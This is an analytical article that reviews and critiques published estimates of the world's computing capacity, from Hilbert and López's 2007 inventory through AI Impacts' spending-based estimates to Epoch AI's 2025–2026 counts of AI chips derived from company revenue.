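Servers and mainframes held 3 percent of the installed capacity of general-purpose machines in 2007, or about 0.19 × 10^18 of 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. Servers were in use a third of the time, so the capacity in use was 0.064 × 10^18. Hilbert and López put this at 11 percent of the capacity in use for all general-purpose machines, so the total in use must have been about 0.58 × 10^18, or 9 percent of installed capacity. We can use that total and the published shares to calculate the hours of use for the other types.

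| Device type, 2007 | Share of installed capacity | Share of capacity in use | Implied use per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% | 1.7 hours |
| Games consoles | 25% | 20% | 1.7 hours |
| Phones and organisers | 6% | 13% | 4.7 hours |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% | 8 hours |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% | Around the clock |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% | Almost none |

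The shares are rounded, so the hours could be off by a fifth or more, but they are still a useful check on the labels. Naik (2014), in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives supercomputers 0.03 percent of installed capacity and calculators 0.3 percent. The two figures must have been swapped, because supercomputers with only 0.03 percent of capacity could not have supplied 4 percent of use, even running day and night.

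These hours include time when the processor was idle, because Hilbert and López had no data on how hard processors worked. This overstates the computing done by some devices more than others. A phone does very little during the hours it is on, while a supercomputer works hard whenever it runs, so the 13 percent for phones is probably much too high and the 4 percent for supercomputers too low.

Naik also cites an estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that home computers use between 0.1 and 1 percent of their capacity. If a personal computer was in use for 7 percent of the day, Kurzweil's range means that it ran at between 1 and 14 percent of full speed during that time. That seems reasonable for typing and browsing, so the two figures are compatible.

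Many readers mistook installed capacity for work done. Naik describes 6.4 × 10^18 as the number of computations per second "actually done worldwide". Popular Science wrote that calculators did 41 percent of all computations in 1986, when most of them were presumably sitting unused. Hilbert and López estimate that the work done in 2007 was at most 0.4 to 0.6 × 10^18 instructions per second, so treating capacity as work done overstates it by a factor of 11 or more.

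### Counts since 2007

No one appears to have repeated the full computing inventory. Hilbert's page for the study lists a 2014 update for storage and telecommunication and a 2017 update for telecommunication, but none for computing. Hilbert's technical note *2014 UPDATE to The World's Technological Capacity to Telecommunicate Information* (2015) covers phone and internet connections in 172 countries. In *Global computing capacity*, a page about the end of 2015, AI Impacts wrote that it knew of no recent, plausible estimate of the world's hardware capacity. Later device-based estimates are much smaller projects that each cover only part of the world's machines.

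The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* (2023) examines how much computing power someone could in practice use on a problem. It leaves out private data centres. It also leaves out phones and home computers, because their owners would have to agree. It measures computing power in 64-bit FLOP/s, the usual unit for supercomputers.

| Part | Calculation | 64-bit FLOP/s |
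|---|---|---|
| The 500 fastest supercomputers, June 2023 | Measured speeds | 5.2 × 10^18 |
| Public cloud servers | 30 million × 500 billion | 15 × 10^18 |
| Older GPUs in the public cloud | Nvidia A100s at just under 10 trillion each | Up to 10 × 10^18 |
| H100s shipping in 2023 | 550,000 × 26 trillion | 14 × 10^18 |
| Sum | | About 44 × 10^18 |

Only the first line is a measurement. The number of servers, which produces the largest entry, is "a wild guess really". A reader commented that China's industry ministry had just announced 197 × 10^18 FLOP/s for China alone, more than four times the sum above for the whole world. The announcement, as the reader quotes it, doesn't state the numerical precision, and its figure may include the private data centres that the post leaves out. A difference in either precision or coverage could account for much of the gap.

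The post then switches precision and reaches a much more dramatic conclusion. In the H100's fast mode for AI, which The Chip Letter treats as 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia rates each chip at 756 trillion FLOP/s, so the new H100s supply about 400 × 10^18. The post compares this with less than 50 × 10^18 for everything already installed and calls it "a factor of 8 increase". But it reaches the second number by assuming that older hardware merely doubles its speed at 32 bits. The A100 has the same fast mode, and Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion FLOP/s. The post's upper limit for older GPUs allows about a million A100s, which would supply some 300 × 10^18. In that case the new chips only slightly exceeded what was already there. (Both ratings assume that the chip can skip zeros, and halve without it.)

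*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024), from the consultancy BCG's think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, estimates how fast computing capacity grew between 1971 and 2023. It uses only those two years, multiplying the number of devices in each category by their average speed. The categories are mainframes and minicomputers for 1971, and personal computers, mobile devices and servers for 2023. By this estimate, total capacity grew by about 60 percent a year.

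This rate is close to Hilbert and López's 61 percent, but over such a long period, even a large error in the total increase barely changes the annual rate. Growth of 60 percent a year for 52 years is a 40-billion-fold increase. If the true increase were ten times larger or smaller, the rate would still be between 53 and 67 percent. The calculation also mixes FLOP/s with instructions per second, which could easily introduce a tenfold error. The estimate therefore supports the long-run growth rate but is little help in determining how much computing power existed in 2023.

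The most recent estimate of the world total comes from DeLong (2026), in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, which he presents as a guess. He suggests 10^22 8-bit operations per second, with most of this in people's pockets and on their desks, and only about 4 percent in supercomputers, heavily used cloud servers and company data centres. His starting points are too low. He cites Hilbert and López for a 2006 figure of 10^17, but their 2007 figure and growth rate imply about 4 × 10^18 for that year for general-purpose machines alone.

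His 2026 total is also too low. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. These chips alone could perform 2.4 to 3.2 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second, which is more than his figure for all the world's computers and at least 60 times the capacity he gives to data centres.

DeLong may still be right that consumer devices hold a large part of the total. Apple rates the AI circuits in the iPhone 15 Pro, from 2023, at 35 trillion operations per second, and a billion phones of that speed would match all the AI chips then running. Most phones in use are slower, but there are several billion of them. To find out whether the world's phones or its data centres have more capacity, researchers would have to count phones by model and age, with a speed for each, as Hilbert and López did for 2007.

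## Estimating capacity from hardware spending and prices

Estimates that start from money instead of device counts use this formula:

stock = (annual spending on hardware ÷ price of one FLOP/s) × years the hardware lasts

The price is what a buyer pays per unit of speed, however much the device is used. For example, a $300 device that can perform 100 billion FLOP/s costs $3 per billion FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this method in 2016 because an earlier estimate of the world's capacity had an absurd implication.

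### Naik's extrapolation

In the earlier estimate, Naik guessed that all the world's computers running at full speed could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s in February 2014. He based this on the 2007 inventory and its growth rates, but did not settle how to convert instructions into FLOPs. MIRI had hired him to help answer questions such as how fast a government could add computing power for an AI project, and its *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)* presented his notes as a "quick and dirty" start.

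The result of such an extrapolation depends on the growth rate. The table starts from the inventory's 1.96 × 10^20 instructions per second and counts each instruction as one FLOP, as Naik's successors did.

| Growth per year | Factor over seven years | Total in 2014 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.8 | 9.3 × 10^20 |
| 61% (general-purpose machines, 1986–2007) | 28 | 5.5 × 10^21 |
| 86% (application-specific chips, 1986–2007) | 77 | 1.5 × 10^22 |
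| 100% (application-specific chips, 2000–2007) | 128 | 2.5 × 10^22 |

The totals at annual rates of 86 and 25 percent differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and by a factor of (1.86 ÷ 1.25)^7, or about 16, after seven.

Naik's lower figure requires growth of 75 percent a year, which was a reasonable guess in 2014. His upper figure requires 240 percent a year for seven years, far more than Hilbert and López found for either class of machine. His notes also give a much smaller estimate, the general-purpose capacity of 2007 multiplied by 15 to 50. He describes this as roughly in the zettaFLOP/s range (10^21), but it is only 0.1 to 0.3 × 10^21.

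### Grace's check against the world's wealth

Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, asked what that much hardware would cost. She first brought Naik's range up to date. At 85 percent a year, two years of growth multiply a total by 3.4, which she rounded to three, giving 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The cheapest hardware AI Impacts had found in April 2015 cost $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $3 × 10^-9 for each FLOP/s. So the world's hardware was worth:

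- at the lower end, 3 × 10^22 × $3 × 10^-9 = $9 × 10^13, or about $100 trillion
- at the upper end, 3 × 10^24 × $3 × 10^-9 = $9 × 10^15, or about $10,000 trillion

Total global wealth was about $250 trillion, so computers would have made up 40 to 4,000 percent of it.

Grace concluded that the hardware estimate was wrong after rejecting two other explanations. She doubted that most hardware was in unusually cheap large projects, because the price survey already included supercomputers, which were not especially cheap. She also doubted that an error in the wealth figure explained the anomaly, because comparing yearly costs with world output produced much the same result. Over a three-year life, $3 per billion FLOP/s comes to $1 a year. At that rate, Naik's range would cost $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year, even without the two years of extra growth, while world output was about $80 trillion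 a year.

### The replacement estimate

AI Impacts (2016) published its own total in February of that year. The calculation has five steps:

1. The world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015.
2. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that buys 1 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
3. Hardware lasts about three years, so the stock is 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21.
4. Most of the known errors make this too high, though probably by less than a factor of four. Dividing the lower end by four gives 7.5 × 10^19.
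5. That is below the 2007 inventory, and the stock is unlikely to have shrunk. The lower end therefore goes up to 2 × 10^20.

The result was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. Only the upper end comes from spending, since the lower end is the inventory's total for 2007.

Grace found it reassuring that the new range amounted to 0.3 to 1.9 percent of world output a year. But the 1.9 percent is the $1,500 billion from the first step divided by world output of $80 trillion, so it isn't independent evidence.

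### Testing the inputs

The spending range is wide because market researchers disagree about how much is spent on hardware. Their definitions probably differ, for instance over whether phones and network equipment count. AI Impacts found that the data company Statista reported $418 billion for 2012 but $987 billion for 2013, and forecast $1,075 billion for 2015. Another Statista forecast put 2016 at about $447 billion. For 2009, a press release carried by Reuters gave $193 billion and Statista gave €296 billion. AI Impacts converted the euros to about $320 billion, apparently at the 2016 exchange rate, but at the 2009 rate of about $1.39 to the euro they come to about $410 billion, more than twice the Reuters figure.

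The calculation also assumes that nearly all of this money bought the cheapest computing available. The survey behind the $3 figure, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018), shows that this assumption is far from true.

| Hardware, April 2015 | Price per billion FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Graphics chips with a processor | $3.22 to $4.17 |
| Titan, an American supercomputer | $5.51 |
| Six other supercomputers | Up to $95 |
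| Processors alone | $11 to $354 |
| Cloud rental for three years | About $160 |

If a fifth of the money went on hardware at $3 and the rest on hardware averaging $50, it would buy a quarter of the computing capacity AI Impacts assumed. That would use up the whole allowance in the fourth step. Some of the money also bought things other than processors. In the one server AI Impacts checked, the four processors cost $22,000 and the complete machine cost $30,000.

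The assumption fails even for AI chips, where buyers care a great deal about speed per dollar. Epoch AI measures these in bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10^12. Assuming that everyone bought the best value would overstate capacity 2.6 times. (Part of the gap is an accounting effect, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturers and Nvidia's at what customers pay.)

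Multiplying by three assumes that purchased capacity is the same every year, but falling prices make it grow even when spending doesn't. If it grows 25 to 61 percent a year, the right multiplier is 2.4 to 2.0. Using three therefore overstates the total by at most about 50 percent, and a longer service life would offset some of that error. AI Impacts admitted that it had no strong basis for assuming that hardware lasts three years.

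Treating an instruction as a FLOP affects the lower end, which comes from the inventory. Data in a footnote to the price survey allow a rough test on one Intel processor from 2013. They imply a rating of about 29 billion instructions per second, and the chip reached 15.7 billion FLOP/s on a floating-point test, which gives 1.9 instructions per FLOP. At that ratio the lower end would fall to 1 × 10^20. But ordinary processors supplied little of the 2007 total, and this test doesn't measure the ratio for graphics chips.

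### The price was probably wrong

The $3 price may be the largest source of error. When AI Impacts surveyed prices again in November 2017, it found graphics chips at $0.03 to $0.30 per billion FLOP/s. *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), a page that AI Impacts kept revising, concedes that the old figure was 10 to 100 times higher than the new one and that two years of progress couldn't explain the difference. The group's records even suggested that prices had been below $1 since 2008.

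Some of the gap arises because the two surveys measured different things. The first used speeds measured in tests and included the cost of a processor as well as the graphics chip. The second counted only the price of the graphics chip and used peak speeds from specifications, which AI Impacts thought could be up to ten times too high. The lowest prices were also for 32-bit arithmetic; the lowest for 64-bit arithmetic were $0.30 to $0.80. AI Impacts never fully resolved the discrepancy.

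A lower price undermines Grace's check and raises the replacement estimate at the same time:

| Price per billion FLOP/s | Naik's lower figure, carried to 2016, as a share of world wealth | What three years of spending would buy (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 36% | 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 |
| $0.30 | 4% | 3 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 |
| $0.03 | 0.4% | 3 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 |

At $0.30, the hardware implied by Naik's lower figure would be expensive but no longer absurd. His upper figure is not credible at any price in the table, because even at $0.03 the hardware would be worth 36 percent of the world's wealth. The last column is still far too generous at the lower prices, since most of the money was spent on things other than the cheapest graphics chips.

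AI Impacts has since added a warning at the top of the 2015 estimate that the page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. It directs readers to a later calculation for graphics chips and Google's TPUs.

### The 2023 estimate for graphics chips and TPUs

That calculation, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), appeared on 3 April 2023. It put the total at 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. The method is still spending over price, but AI Impacts applied it year by year:

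capacity = sum over years of (spending on GPUs × FLOP/s per dollar × share still working)

This removes the assumption that purchases were flat. It also replaces the cheapest price with a trend line from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. For the best guess, AI Impacts assumed that GPUs last six years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The lower bound uses three years, which matches failures in data centres, and the upper bound assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works.

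TPUs hardly affect the result. Google had reported 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s for its Oklahoma data centre, and AI Impacts added guesses for the six other sites with TPUs to reach 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than 1 percent of the overall total. The spending figures matter much more, and come from consulting firms whose methods are behind paywalls. AI Impacts believed that these figures included the graphics circuits built into phones and laptops, but couldn't be sure. If the figures leave those circuits out, the estimate could be much too low.

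To test whether this estimate was plausible, AI Impacts calculated that training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, used about 0.01 percent of this capacity for 64 days. The test rules out very little, since 0.1 or 0.001 percent would have seemed just as plausible.

A reader's estimate in the comments under the 2015 page is a more useful comparison, once corrected. He put the total capacity of the world's computers and phones in November 2021 at 12 × 10^18 FLOP/s, based on 4 billion devices at 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s each. But he had just said that a typical machine manages a few teraflops, and three teraflops is 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Correcting this error multiplies his total by a thousand, to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is three times the AI Impacts figure. Three teraflops is high for a phone, so the two estimates are compatible.

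The estimate counts ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for GPUs and 16-bit arithmetic for TPUs. According to a note added in December 2024, the figures are probably peak rates. In a comment under *Trends in GPU price-performance* on the forum LessWrong, one of the study's authors later called 32-bit speed the wrong measure for modern machine learning, because it ignores the special circuits that AI chips use at lower precision. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, a thirtieth of its 8-bit rate. The equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025, with a combined 32-bit rate of about 10^21 FLOP/s, only a quarter of the GPU total from early 2023. The 2023 figure mainly reflects graphics hardware in consumer devices, so it cannot be used to estimate the world's AI computing capacity.

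### Did growth collapse after 2007?

Compared with the 2007 inventory, the 2015 estimate implied growth of 0 to 25 percent a year, far below the rates of the previous two decades. AI Impacts found this slow growth puzzling. It suggested that prices had stopped falling as fast or that spending had dropped, and called for more research.

Much of the slowdown came from the assumed hardware price. In an addition to her post, Grace valued 2007 hardware at $5 per billion instructions per second. If an instruction counts as a FLOP, the price fell only from $5 to $3 in eight years, so flat spending would buy only 1.7 times as much capacity. Direct measurements show faster improvement, although they disagree widely.

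| Hardware | Period | Growth in performance per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in general (AI Impacts) | About 25 years to 2017 | 78% |
| Processors, official US price index | 2009–2013 | 6% |
| Processors, quality-adjusted index (Byrne and colleagues) | 2009–2013 | 72% |
| Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit (AI Impacts) | Up to 2017 | 15% to 26% |
| 470 GPUs, 32-bit (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 33% |
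| Average AI chip bought (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 49% |

The first and fourth rows come from AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*. The two rows for processors cover the same products in the same years. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that the official index missed most of the decline because Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when better ones came out. Their index, which adjusts for performance, fell 42 percent a year, while the official index fell 6 percent. Over four years the two indexes diverge by a factor of seven, so two capacity estimates that updated the same old price with different indexes would also differ by a factor of seven.

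The 2007 baseline was probably too high as well. Projecting back from the 2023 total at Epoch AI's 33 percent a year, with flat spending, gives about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s for GPUs in 2007, and less if spending grew. The inventory's figure for application-specific chips, most of it from GPUs, is 1.9 × 10^20. A baseline at least a few times too high would make later growth look slower than it was.

Counts of servers, which don't depend on prices, also show faster growth. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from a think tank under China's industry ministry, multiplies each year's worldwide shipments of servers and AI chips by an average speed, adds up six years of the results, and includes supercomputers. It leaves out personal computers and phones. Its total for 2020 was 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 32 bits, up 39 percent from 2019. Yicai Global reports later figures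 from the same series of 6.2 × 10^20 for 2021, up 44 percent, and 9.1 × 10^20 for 2022, up 47 percent. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025) gives China 4.35 × 10^20 in 2023, or 31 percent of the world total. This implies a world total of about 1.4 × 10^21, up about 55 percent from 2022.

Growth did slow after 2007, at least in 32-bit terms. If the earlier growth rate of 86 percent had continued, the world would have had 2 × 10^24 FLOP/s by early 2023, more than 500 times AI Impacts' estimate for GPUs and TPUs. Even the upper bound of that estimate is below 10^22, the minimum Naik gave nine years earlier. Grace was therefore probably right to reject his range, although the price she used made the case look stronger than it was. But the estimated growth of only 0 to 25 percent is due more to an inflated price and a high baseline than to the actual slowdown.

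## Counting AI chips from company accounts

The most detailed current total covers only AI chips. Like AI Impacts, Epoch AI divides an amount of money by a price, but it uses the revenue that chip designers report to their shareholders. It does this separately for each chip model and each quarter, so it doesn't have to assume that everyone buys the cheapest hardware. It still has to estimate each model's share of revenue and average price, because chip companies rarely publish either.

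### Nvidia's revenue, model by model

For each Nvidia model the calculation is:

chips sold = compute revenue × share from that model ÷ revenue per chip

Nvidia reports compute revenue every quarter. This revenue covers AI chips and the servers around them but not the networking equipment that connects them. It was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. A few percent of it comes from software and cloud services, which Epoch AI subtracts.

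The shares come mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they said that Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the following quarter. They also reported $4.6 billion in sales of the H20, the model for China, in spring 2025, which is about 400,000 chips at roughly $11,400 each.

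Prices are harder to determine because Nvidia publishes no price list. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts put the price of the H100, the first Hopper chip, at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later the research firm SemiAnalysis said Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000. Some reported prices are for the chip alone, while others are for a share of a complete server, which costs about 38 percent more than the eight H100s inside it. Nvidia sells most of its chips without the server. In 2023 server parts probably made up less than a tenth of its data-centre revenue, but they still made revenue per chip higher than the price of a chip.

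Epoch AI uses simulation to account for the uncertainty. The program picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as a Hopper price between $27,000 and $35,000 for 2023, and calculates the number of chips. After many repetitions, the median result becomes the estimate and the middle 90 percent of results becomes the interval. For the B300, the later of the two main Blackwell chips, Epoch AI estimates sales of 541,000 in the third quarter of 2025, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000. These intervals reflect only the ranges entered for the inputs, so the simulation would not reveal the error if the true price lay outside its range.

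### The comparison with Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, worth $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the number of Blackwell chips is half his figure, or 3 million.

| Shipped through October 2025, outside China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
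|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |

The Hopper figure depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Multiplying Nvidia's compute revenue by Hopper's share of it gives about $126 billion. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, but 5 million at $25,000, the average price that Huang's two figures imply. Epoch AI prefers a price close to $30,000 because nobody would round 5 million down to 4 million.

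That is $26 billion more than the revenue Huang mentioned. Epoch AI suggests that he may have rounded, or that some of the revenue came from server parts, software, or the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip whose sales the model counts as Hopper sales. The model may also have counted some revenue from Blackwell or the older A100 as Hopper revenue. No single explanation seems large enough to account for the difference. The L40, for instance, would need sales of close to $20 billion, but one analyst had forecast $2 to 3 billion for 2023.

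Several of them together could be enough. Subtracting $3 billion for the L40, a tenth of the revenue for server parts and 4 percent for software reduces the $126 billion to about $105 billion, which Huang could well have called $100 billion. In that case, customers paid roughly $25,000 for the chip itself, while Nvidia earned about $30,000 per chip shipped, including the extras. The formula should use the higher figure because the revenue it divides includes the extras.

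The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a bug had made the program use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it in January 2026 pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which returned the count almost to where it had started. Using Nvidia's statement to choose a price is sensible, but the same statement can't then confirm the result.

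Blackwell is therefore the better test, and the model's estimate for it is 15 percent below Huang's figure. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since 2.54 million chips would be 5 million by Huang's way of counting, not 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited too much revenue to Hopper, that its Blackwell prices may be too high, or that Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than Epoch assumed.

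The first explanation accounts for about half the gap. Cutting the Hopper count to exactly 4 million would free about $9 billion, enough for some 230,000 of the 460,000 Blackwells missing from the model. Lowering the average Blackwell price by about 8 percent, from $39,000 to $36,000, would account for the rest. That price is well within the reported range, so the two errors together could plausibly explain the gap.

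The discrepancy has a modest effect on the world total. Replacing both modelled counts with Nvidia's own would raise Nvidia's capacity through October 2025 by 8 percent, from 11.4 million to about 12.2 million H100e. The increase would be smaller if the missing chips were the cheaper, slower versions.

### The other designers

Adding up the rows of Epoch AI's table of 28 January 2026 shows how much of the total depends on each company.

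| Designer | Main evidence in January 2026 | H100e sold by end of September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its reported compute revenue | 10.7 million | 64% |
| Google | Revenue of its supplier, Broadcom | 2.8 million | 17% |
| Amazon | Size of its data centres | 1.5 million | 9% |
| AMD | Part of its data-centre revenue | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | 0.6 million | 3% |
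| Total | | 16.5 million | 100% |

(The entries are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.)

Google doesn't say how many of its AI chips, called TPUs, it buys. It designs them with Broadcom, which also orders them from the factory, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year. Its executives said roughly 65 to 70 percent of this came from custom processors, which works out to $8 to 8.5 billion. The only other large customer was Meta, whose spending of $987 million is public because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting it leaves about $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about $12 billion.

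No price list exists for TPUs either, so Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make, from the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The result is sensitive to the margin. The newest TPU in the table, the v7, costs roughly $5,000 to make. Google would pay $10,000 for it at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent, so the same spending would buy 30 percent fewer chips at the higher margin. Epoch AI uses this whole range, with a median price of $12,000. Two outside reports put the price at $12,000 and $13,000, but a third puts it at $8,000.

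This method is also getting harder to use. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in one quarter of 2026, as Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports, compared with $20 billion in its entire 2025 financial year. In the same quarter, Broadcom began shipping a chip for OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Google's share of the revenue was fairly easy to work out when there was only one other customer to subtract. With more customers, most of which don't publish what they spend, the estimate will depend more on guesswork.

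AMD told investors that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. In most quarters, though, it reports their revenue together with that of ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split. Epoch's guesses for the AI share run from 25 to 53 percent for the first three quarters of 2025.

Huawei's numbers come directly from analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The investment firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and gets 530,000 H100e with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is too narrow, because at Epoch AI's own conversion rates Bernstein's figures come to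 about 390,000 H100e and the Commerce Department's to no more than 155,000, both outside it. Epoch AI does warn readers, in the notes to the January table, not to take Huawei's intervals too literally.

Cambricon, a Chinese designer that Epoch AI added after January, is the smallest company in the count and the best documented. Its annual report states that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. About 7,000 were small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. At 0.26 of an H100 each, they add only 29,000 H100e to the world total.

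### Two large corrections

Amazon was the least certain entry from the start. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the company had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and wrote in the notes to its table that it was "relatively confident" the number exceeded 2 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted that figure in March, cutting its estimate by 44 percent.

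The first estimate had relied on satellite images and company statements about two data-centre sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. The resulting count of about a million chips at those sites was probably close. The error came from scaling it up to all Trainium2s. Epoch AI assumed that the sites held 70 to 85 percent of the Trainium2s that Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2s. A simulation with those ranges gives 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure implies that the two sites held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2s in existence, so both percentages must have been near the top of their ranges.

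On 29 January, by contrast, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Google's computing capacity by 36 percent. After talking to experts, it had concluded that Google's production switches to each new TPU much faster than it had assumed. Its estimates of the number of chips and their cost rose by only 5 percent and 3 percent.

Capacity changed so much more than cost because newer chips provide far more capacity per dollar. In Epoch AI's model, a v5e costs Google about $2,700 and counts as 0.2 of an H100, while its successor, the v6e, costs $4,100 and counts as 0.93. Each dollar moved from the v5e to the v6e therefore buys about three times as much capacity, so even an exact figure for Google's spending would not have prevented this error.

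These corrections are better evidence of the likely error than the published intervals are. The correction to the Google estimate was within the factor of about 1.5 that Epoch AI allows for most of its estimates, but the first Trainium2 estimate was 1.8 times too high. Both corrections came less than three months after the data first appeared.

The two changes had little effect on the world total, partly because they happened to nearly cancel out. Google's added about 0.8 million H100e and Amazon's removed about 0.7 million. Even if both had been in the same direction, the total would have changed by less than a tenth, because Nvidia's chips make up most of it and Nvidia's figures are based on audited revenue.

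The total for a fixed date confirms this. The January table comes to 16.5 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI put the figure for the same date at about 16 million. The cut to the Trainium2 estimate removes roughly 0.6 million H100e, which accounts for the whole difference. A later spending table on Epoch AI's page about performance per dollar also puts spending on Trainium2 in the third quarter of 2025 at $1.2 billion, about half the January figure. Its figure for Blackwell differs from January's by around 1 percent, about what its adjustment for inflation would produce.

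### The latest total

In January 2026, Epoch AI announced a total of "more than 15 million" H100e. This was probably the total for the end of September 2025, since subtracting the later increase for Google from the 28 January table gives 15.8 million for that date. The May release gives 20 million for chips sold by the end of 2025, so the rise is mostly one more quarter of sales rather than growth between January and May.

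The total of 20 million H100-equivalents is separate from the count of physical chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Both figures are right, because the average chip at that date happened to equal about one H100. The H20 and the older TPUs count for much less than that, and the Blackwells for much more. Since then, the total in H100-equivalents has grown faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU.

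Final figures arrive slowly. Epoch AI's study of which companies own the world's AI chips covers the period up to the end of 2025 because the data for early 2026 weren't final. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the sales database was last updated on 24 November 2026.

Published growth rates give a rough total for more recent dates. About 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, the first three quarters of 2026 added about 19 million, for a total near 40 million at the end of September. Epoch AI also reported in November that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September, the total would have grown from 16 million to 42 million. The two calculations share much of the same data, so their agreement mainly shows that the published figures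 are consistent with each other.

### Why growth fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold

Both growth rates describe quarterly sales, although Epoch AI presented the older one as growth in total capacity. The older rate starts in 2022 and the newer one in 2024. Most of the difference comes from 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The January table shows how unusual that year's sales were.

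| Quarter | H100e sold | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 0.09 million | |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 0.53 million | 5.9 times |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90 million | 3.6 times |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9 times |

Part of the growth recorded in 2024 isn't real, because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin that year and their chips appear all at once. Epoch AI judged the effect on its trend to be minimal because these companies made less than 10 percent of chips at the time. But in its January table they account for 25 percent of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, though the cut to Trainium2 has since reduced their share. Capacity from Nvidia and Google alone grew 2.9-fold in 2024, compared with 3.6-fold for all the companies together.

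Another flaw in the data probably had the opposite effect, lowering the estimated growth rate. Data for the last quarter of 2025 were still incomplete in January, which made sales appear to collapse. An exponential trend fitted to the complete quarters in the table rises 3.9-fold a year. Including the incomplete quarters at either end lowers this to 3.4-fold, close to the published 3.3, so Epoch AI probably included them.

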